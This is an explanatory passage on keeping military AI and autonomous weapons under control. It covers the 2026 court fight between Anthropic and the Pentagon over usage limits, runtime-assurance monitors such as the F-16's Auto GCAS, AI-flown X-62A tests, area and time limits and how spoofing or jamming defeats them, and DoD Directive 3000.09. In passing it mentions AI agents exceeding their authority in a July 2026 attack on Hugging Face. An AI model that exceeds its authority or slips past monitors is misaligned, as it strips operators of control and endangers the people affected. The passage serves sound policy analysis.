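In 2026, a disagreement over such terms went before two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a decision based on written evidence without a trial. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

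That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. For three months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office oversees DARPA. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to a company, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier.

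Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a status that excludes a company from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

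Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. The formal designations followed on March 3, under two statutes.

In a four-page memo, Michael justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they said, it supports his argument, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence in the record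 that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage limits.

The Pentagon held more broadly that elected leaders and their appointees, acting within the law, should decide how to fight. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) made a narrower version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He granted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

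Anthropic argued that it could decline to sell Claude for two purposes, and that the government was punishing it for saying so in public. It did not claim a right to Pentagon contracts.

### Two courts, two statutes

Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. As further evidence, she cited an email Michael sent Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier or to end its contracts lawfully.

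The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

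On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

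Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages MeriTalk quotes, she objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The two rulings conflict more over the government's motive than over the definition of a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since only one of the two statutes requires an adversary. But Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the majority saw a failed contract negotiation.

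The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the ban as binding, even though Lin has permanently blocked the other designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek,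 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What a supplier's limits can do

The two courts focused on different stages of Claude's lifecycle. Lin dealt mostly with what Anthropic could do after delivery, and the evidence on that was one-sided. Once Claude is delivered, the Pentagon and its contractors can observe it and stop it. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model that the military is already running, so it had to rely on the contract to enforce its limits.

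The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with training, which happens before delivery and shapes what a model will refuse to do. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority's worry is therefore whether the Pentagon can predict what the model will do. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it, but with any supplier's model, testers can miss a refusal that appears only in a situation they didn't try. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and rested its case on a lack of trust in Anthropic.

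One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard against autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of them, but the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, as Hegseth told Anthropic. A refusal would be more effective if competitors insisted on the same terms, or if the military had come to rely on a single model. Trump's order allowed six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that replacing it was inconvenient but possible.

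Both positions leave open who should set the limits. A private company answers to its owners and customers, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still not want a chief executive to make the final decisions on national defense. But "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind. Congress could set binding limits for every supplier, which would make the company's terms and the secretary's preferences matter less.

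### Why some technologies spread slowly

Military technologies differ in how readily they spread, although people often say that any of them is bound to spread once it exists. Armed drones and EternalBlue have spread widely, but stealth aircraft and nuclear weapons have spread much less.

DARPA's first stealth demonstrator flew in 1977, and the US Air Force had an operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, by 1983. No other country put a stealth fighter of its own design into service until China did in 2017. Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Lockheed's engineers had drawn on a theory of how radar waves scatter from edges, which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962, yet the Soviet Union did not build a stealth aircraft. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, but no copy quickly followed, even though the wreckage was available to study.

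Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in the journal *International Security* in 2019 that modern weapons are so complex that they are far harder to copy than a battleship was a century ago. Much of the skill needed to make them is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. Someone who steals the drawings of a stealth aircraft still lacks the experience of the people who learned to build its engines and maintain its coatings.

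Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many experts feared. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, more than 80 years after the first test. The main barrier has been making enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires large and expensive plants that inspectors can often detect. Designing a bomb is a smaller obstacle. In an experiment during the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design.

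Libya had money, weapon design documents and smuggled centrifuge parts. It was still far from a nuclear bomb when it abandoned its program in 2003, which suggests that it was short of skilled people.

| Technology | What a newcomer must obtain | Speed of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium, large plants, experienced specialists | Nine countries in about 80 years |
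| Stealth fighters | Advanced factories, huge budgets, decades of design experience | 34 years until a second country fielded its own |
| Large armed drones | Mostly ordinary aviation parts and skills, or a willing seller | From 3 countries to about 20 in nine years |
| A leaked hacking tool | A copy | Four weeks from leak to worldwide attack |
| An openly released AI model | A copy and suitable computers | Immediate |

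In these cases, scarce materials and tacit knowledge slowed the spread much more reliably than secrecy did. High costs also slowed it, but cheap weapons don't have to be copies of expensive ones. Jacobsen told Brosnahan that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan spent $25 to $100 on homemade bombs that destroyed costly American equipment, and that DARPA had no good way to counter them.

Politics, as well as physics, slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Most countries joined a treaty against acquiring them, and many had an ally's protection or didn't want a bomb. South Africa built six and dismantled them. But no comparable treaty or taboo discouraged governments from buying armed drones. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of politics from that of scarce uranium with much confidence.

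The ability to train a leading AI model spreads slowly, as with a stealth program, because training takes vast numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and engineers who know how to use them. A finished model can spread much faster because it takes far fewer resources to run and almost none to copy. A government that wants to slow the spread of AI therefore has its best chance in controlling chips and training, or in protecting the model's weights from theft. Once someone publishes the weights, the government can't recall the copies, just as the NSA couldn't recall its hacking tools after the Shadow Brokers leaked them.

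A delay can be valuable even when a technology is certain to spread eventually. Microsoft released its fix for Windows two months before WannaCry, and the organizations that installed it in that time were protected from EternalBlue.

### What openness gains

DARPA could have kept TCP/IP secret and run the ARPANET as a private military network. That would have prevented the Morris worm, but it would probably have prevented the internet too. Nobody in the 1970s could have listed what people would later do with the internet. An agency that releases a technology gives up some ability to predict how people will use it, and the unpredicted uses may bring most of the benefit.

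Openness can also improve security. The NSA kept a flaw secret to exploit it, and attackers eventually used it against hospitals. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw at once, the fix would have come years earlier, though the NSA would have lost the intelligence it gathered through it. Openly released AI models have also helped defenders, including Hugging Face's analysts when they investigated the July attack.

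The harm from releasing a technology depends partly on whether the owner gives away a copy or only access. The United States lets anyone use the Global Positioning System, but it controls the satellites. Until 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it can still deny the signal in a particular region. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers and sells access can likewise cut off an abusive customer, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights after it published them.

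When the owner of a technology sets the terms of access, users have to trust the owner, a drawback the Pentagon would recognize from its dispute with Anthropic. China and the European Union did not want to depend on GPS, which Washington could withdraw, so both built their own satellite navigation systems.

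## Engineering limits and ways to stop a system

A government that loses a weapon can still keep a thief from using it if the weapon won't work without a secret code. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Leaders want nuclear weapons to work every time they give a valid order and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). Deterrence depends on "always", because an enemy who thought a surprise attack could block the order to retaliate might be tempted to launch one. But almost anything that stops unauthorized people from firing a weapon can also delay authorized people.

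In 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American soldier. After reading their report, President Kennedy halted the spread of these weapons to allied bases, and engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, hurried to develop a coded lock. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. To placate the military, officials changed the lock's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO.

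A permissive action link keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, according to War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. The first ones were little more than combination locks. A thief who tried one four-digit code every ten seconds would find the right one within 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock shuts down after ten wrong attempts, the thief's chance of guessing it is one in 100,000. Later designs also encrypt information that the warhead needs to fire, so bypassing the lock doesn't help, and some wreck the weapon without a nuclear explosion if anyone tampers with it.

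The lock prevents unauthorized people who have a weapon from using it. The NSA's stolen hacking tool had no such protection. The lock does not prevent a weapon from being used on a mistaken order from someone authorized to give one.

A weapon that needs a code is useless if the code doesn't reach the crew in time, or if an attack kills everyone who knows it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denies this. Britain's missile submarines need no code from shore, because after an attack there might be nobody left to send one.

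The two-person rule, which requires at least two people to agree on a step involving nuclear weapons, is another way to manage the dilemma. Suppose that in a given year a launch officer has a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to fire without orders and a one-in-100 chance of failing to carry out a genuine order. If two officers must act together, and their failings are unrelated, the chance of an unauthorized launch drops to one in 100 million, while the chance that a genuine order fails rises only to about one in 50. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the rule can make "never" far more reliable with only a small loss to "always".

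The rule helps less if both officers can fail for the same reason, such as receiving the same forged order. It also usually doesn't apply to a country's top leaders. Several nuclear-armed countries concentrate the legal authority to order a nuclear strike, and the US president can order one without anyone's agreement. War on the Rocks describes "dead hand" systems that would ensure a launch even if the country's leaders were dead. A government that builds one gives up much of its ability to stop its own weapons in exchange for greater certainty that they will fire.

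### How runtime assurance works

A lock controls whether anyone can start using a weapon. A fast aircraft or drone also needs something that can correct it while it is moving, and its main software may be too complicated for engineers to check fully. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how to limit such software from outside. In runtime assurance, a simple, checked monitor takes over from a complex controller before it leaves safe limits. The version that switches to a backup repeats these steps many times a second:

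1. The complex controller, which could be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would put the vehicle a moment later.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a simple backup maneuver and checks that it would stay within the limits and end somewhere safe.
4. If it would, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

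Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car heading for a wall. The car hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall until it touches it, but by then it is too late to brake. It is safe only while it still has room to stop:

speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) ≤ distance to the wall

Suppose the car is moving at 20 meters per second and can slow by 8 meters per second every second. It needs 25 meters to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car travels 2 meters between checks. When the wall is 28 meters away, the monitor lets the controller keep going, because the car will still have 26 meters at the next check. At 26 meters, the monitor overrides the controller and the brakes go on, because the next check would come at 24 meters, too close to stop. The car stops 1 meter from the wall.

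On a wet road, the same monitor would fail. If the car can slow by only 6 meters per second every second, it needs more than 33 meters to stop. It would start braking 26 meters from the wall and hit it at about 9 meters per second. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the vehicle behaves very differently from the model. Engineers can assume the worst road instead, but the car must then brake earlier even on a dry one.

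The great advantage of this design is that engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. The complex controller can grow more complicated, or change overnight, without making verification harder. In commercial aviation, regulators demand protection against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and nobody knows how to show by testing that a large neural network meets that standard. Hobbs and colleagues still don't think engineers should put an untrustworthy controller behind a good monitor. The monitor is supposed to add confidence in a controller that engineers already have some reason to trust.

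### How close an F-16 can get to the ground

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance to keep pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). To prevent them, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the complex controller.

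The F-16's backup maneuver is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity. While the pilot flies, the computer keeps projecting the path this maneuver would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the projected path touches the buffer, the computer flies the maneuver, then returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the ground.

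Engineers had to decide how long the system should wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still missed the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. With less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system can act without interrupting one.

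In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, saw the danger in time and called on him three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and the instructor had no other way to intervene. At the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate it had been falling, the jet would have dropped about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

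Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014 and that it had saved two pilots within four months. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The higher figure may be more recent. Both counts come from organizations that built the system, and nobody can be certain that a particular pilot would have crashed without it. But the system activates only once an alert pilot would have acted, so a pilot it rescues was probably in serious trouble. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, and extended it to the F-35 in 2019.

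A larger buffer might lead to more deaths, because it could trigger unnecessary pull-ups and prompt pilots to switch the system off. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. A pilot can interrupt the maneuver, turn the system off, or choose a smaller buffer for low flying. The system also does not intervene during landing and refueling.

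### What a monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, can safely wait until just before a crash becomes unavoidable because engineers know where that point is. The terrain is mapped, test pilots can measure how the aircraft pulls out of a dive, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had no comparable knowledge of where their fallout would spread.

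Even so, the monitor depends on its sensor data. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that could make Auto GCAS roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, other software checks for failed parts and keeps Auto GCAS from acting if it finds one, which also leaves the pilot without the system's protection against hitting the ground.

A vehicle with several limits can reach two of them at once. Suppose a drone is about to hit a hillside and can avoid it only by leaving the area where it is allowed to fly. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, so the drone would clear the hill and cross the boundary. That is sensible on a test range but could be serious along a hostile border. Engineers can write a single monitor that considers both limits together, but at much greater cost and with more logic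 to check.

Hobbs and colleagues consider "Who checks the checker?" a key question about these systems. Engineers answer it by keeping the monitor simple enough to analyze mathematically. This works for altitude and position, which take a few numbers to describe. Telling whether a truck is carrying soldiers or a family is much harder. A monitor would need recognition software about as complicated as the weapon's own to do that, and it could then make the same mistakes. Runtime assurance could stop an armed drone from crashing or leaving its area, but it wouldn't have stopped the Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado.

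### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program tested how far people could trust AI to fly a fighter, starting with computer simulations. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, an AI built by Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the AI exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have.

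DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded AI agents into a real jet in December 2022, less than three years after those programs had flown only simulated ones. The jet was the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified decades earlier to imitate how other aircraft handle. It had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it first flew against an F-16 with a human pilot.

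The testers increased the danger in steps. The AI flew defensive maneuvers first, then offensive ones, and the two jets eventually passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout to monitor it, and they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that officials did not disclose who won the dogfights.

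Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the program, or nearly 5,000 per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they sometimes revised the software overnight and flew it the next morning. An airline could not work this way, but it was acceptable here because people on board could take back control and the tests took place on a range where a failure would endanger few others.

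The flights showed that this method of testing was safe, but not that the AI would be safe without a pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where they took place, presents them as proof that such AI can be safe in aerospace. The evidence is good but limited. If a program goes 21 flights without the pilots having to intervene, statistics alone can rule out only a rate of needed interventions above about one flight in seven, with 95 percent confidence, and that assumes the same software flew every time.

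Later tests relied less on simulated information about the target. In April 2026, an AI agent in the X-62A flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The difference matters because real sensor data is often incomplete, ambiguous and noisy, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. All the flights had a safety pilot.

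In a second program on the X-62A that month, called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. This test is more relevant to control than the dogfights, but the Air Force's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't report how often the rules were needed or whether they ever failed.

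In July 2026, DARPA and the Air Force moved from this one unusual aircraft to ordinary F-16s. According to DARPA (2026), an added kit lets AI operate the jet's controls and sensors without changing its core software, and the pilot can take back control by flipping a switch. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that the jets flew in June to show they were airworthy, and that a test pilot stays in the cockpit whenever the AI flies. DARPA will use the jets in the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program, where it plans to progress from single aircraft to groups.

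James Valpiani, who managed the program until that month, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war. One of these questions arises because DARPA hopes the research will help people command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no one on board to flip the switch.

### Limits on area, time and target

If nobody is on board, developers can still restrict what a weapon attacks, where, and for how long. Britain's Brimstone missile looks for vehicles with its own radar. The crew that launches it can program it to start searching only after it has passed a certain point, and to destroy itself if it finds nothing in the area they chose. Israel's Harpy drone circles over a region and dives only at transmitters that resemble enemy radar, which spares most civilian objects.

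These limits make a weapon's behavior easier to predict without improving its software. Suppose a drone scans a strip 1 kilometer wide at 100 kilometers per hour, over land with two civilian trucks per square kilometer. In 30 minutes it covers 50 square kilometers and passes 100 trucks. If it mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, it will do so on about one flight in ten. With a limit of 3 minutes, it passes ten trucks and makes the mistake on about one flight in 100. Over empty sea, it would have no civilian trucks to mistake.

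The shorter flight also gives the drone much less chance of finding its target, so commanders have a reason to relax the limit. The calculation depends on commanders knowing what is in the area. If refugees arrive after the launch, a boundary drawn that morning won't protect them, though a time limit will at least keep the commander's information from getting very old. Restricting the type of target fails if the description fits the wrong object, or if an enemy puts a radar on a hospital roof.

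An enemy can attack an area limit. Most drones locate themselves with satellite signals, which are weak when they reach the ground. A false signal can make a drone calculate that it is still inside its permitted area after it has left. Other sensors can check the drone's position, but they add cost and have their own errors. A time limit is sturdier because it needs only a clock. Some American land mines destroy themselves after a preset period of four hours to 15 days. If self-destruction fails, the battery that the mine needs to explode runs down within a few months.

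### When the enemy jams the link

The obvious way to stop a weapon from a distance is to send it a command. The command needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam in war.

A jammer often has an advantage over a drone's operator because it is closer to the drone, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 20 kilometers from its operator and 2 kilometers from an enemy jammer of the same power, the jamming reaches it 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the operator, but the jammer's owner can respond to them. In 2023, researchers at RUSI, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and pointed to Russian electronic warfare as a major cause.

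A main reason armed forces want autonomy is that it lets weapons keep working when they lose contact with their operators. A DARPA program called CODE developed software that let groups of drones work together under one person's supervision and continue the mission if they lost contact. In 2019 tests in Arizona, the drones did this with their communications and satellite navigation cut off. Armed forces are therefore most likely to use autonomous weapons when operators can't call them back. The drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut had no communications link during the attack.

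Designers have to choose what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. If it aborts its mission, by flying home or destroying itself, an enemy can defeat it with only a jammer. If it carries on, the enemy's jammer also blocks the operators' stop command. This is the always/never dilemma again, and the pressures of battle push designers toward "always".

Governments made the same choice with nuclear missiles. Test missiles carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them if they stray off course. The United States doesn't put this device on the missiles it would use in war, so nobody can recall or destroy them after launch. The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 for adding it as a last defense against an accidental or unauthorized launch. Opponents worried that an enemy might learn the codes and destroy an entire retaliatory strike in flight. Modern encryption makes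 that unlikely, but a military that relies on its missiles for deterrence may not accept even a small chance of it.

As a compromise between abandoning its mission and continuing it, a drone that loses contact could keep navigating and collecting images with its weapon locked, or attack only a target that a person had approved before the link failed. The operator can also control the drone through a thin optical fiber that trails behind it, which no jammer can block. Both sides in Ukraine have flown large numbers of these drones since 2024. The fiber adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. But within that range the operator can still watch and stop the drone, so jamming does not always justify giving up those abilities.

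### DARPA research on control itself

DARPA has also made control the goal of some of its research. In 2024 it announced ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a program to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. By the end of that year, DARPA had hired seven teams, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Their assignment was to build benchmarks and the simulated scenarios to go with them, and it did not include building weapons.

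Such a measure could help a commander decide where to forbid a weapon's use, for example if a drone had proved reliable at finding tanks in open country but not in towns. But the teams would first have to agree on the right answer in each scenario, and experienced officers disagree about hard cases. A good score could also mislead, because developers under pressure to field a weapon might tune it to a known benchmark. Someone with authority would still have to refuse a weapon that did badly, since a benchmark can't stop its use. The plan and contracts DARPA announced in 2024 can't show whether any of this works.

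Safe Genes, which began in 2017, produced more concrete results. DARPA gave seven teams $65 million over four years to develop ways to control, block and reverse gene editing. A particular concern was the gene drive, a genetic change that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all offspring inherit it instead of the usual half.

Suppose a gene drive that works perfectly and does its carriers no harm makes up 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a population. If *q* is its share in one generation, its share in the next is 1 − (1 − *q*)². The share rises to about 2 percent, then 4, then 8, and passes 99 percent after nine generations, which some mosquitoes could complete in under a year. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 percent. Real drives are less efficient, and resistance can evolve, but someone who released one by mistake would have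 little time to notice and no way to collect the insects.

One of the teams, at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, found small molecules that switch off Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in much gene editing. Researchers at Imperial College London, with DARPA's support, engineered mosquitoes that carry a protein which blocks a gene drive. When they released these mosquitoes into cages where a drive was spreading, the drive did not wipe out the population. At MIT, Kevin Esvelt's group worked on the "daisy drive", which is designed to stop after a limited time. It splits a drive into a chain of parts, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears. The second then loses its support, and eventually the whole drive stops spreading.

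Of these, the mosquito result comes closest to a way of stopping something already loose, but the experiment was done in cages. A wild population is larger and scattered, and the blocking mosquitoes would have to reach every part of it that the drive had reached. They also carry an engineered gene, so releasing them would halt the drive without restoring the original population. A daisy drive limits itself only if its maker builds it that way, and a government or group that wanted to cause lasting harm could leave the limit out, just as it could build a copied drone without the timer.

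## Military rules, reviews and international law

A timer or a fixed search area limits a weapon only if someone requires the developers to build it in. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets that requirement for American autonomous weapons and names the officials who can refuse to let a weapon go ahead. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) traces the directive to about 2009, when weapon designers asked the secretary of defense's office how much autonomy it would allow. The U.S. Department of Defense answered in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which it later replaced with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

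### What the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can override it, so Patriot is autonomous in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, one by one or as a specific group.

Whether an attack is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator chooses the target. If an officer sends a missile after a particular column of tanks and the missile's software picks which tank to hit, the attack is semi-autonomous. If the officer sends the missile to find any tank of a certain model in a valley, the attack is autonomous, because a model is a type of target and not a specific group. The missile could be the same in both cases. If its makers intend it to work both ways, it needs review as an autonomous weapon.

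The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed aircraft and vehicles, or cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who counted armed drones, then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. He said that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include cyber systems in the directive (DefenseScoop, 2023). Those policies may well be strict, but the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons would not cover a military agent that did what AI agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That attack is the best-documented case of AI agents exceeding their authority.

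### Human judgment and testing

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for international talks in Geneva, the US government explained that no single level suits every situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. A commander may exercise judgment hours before an attack, by choosing the type of target, the area and the time.

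This flexibility has a practical purpose. A ship may have to shoot down several missiles within seconds, and it could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. But such a vague standard also makes violations hard to prove. If senior officials find that a weapon allows an appropriate level of judgment, an outsider has no measure by which to show that they are wrong.

The testing requirements are more specific. Developers must check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behavior. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. After any later software change, testers must confirm that the safety features still work. A weapon that retrained itself during a mission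 probably could not meet that last requirement.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, goes through the 2023 revision clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, while the new one requires it to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee what a weapon will do in a war. The old version limited only how long an attack could last, and the revision is stricter because it also limits the area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

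The directive does not specify how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Developers must reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims, which the directive says does not mean never engaging targets. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether 3,000 successful tests would be enough for approval.

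### Who can say no

A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. At each one, three officials must all approve it.

| Stage | Who can stop the weapon |
|---|---|
| DARPA research and early prototypes | The head of the DARPA office or the agency's director |
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
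| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, or the vice chairman |
| In use | The military commander responsible for the operation |

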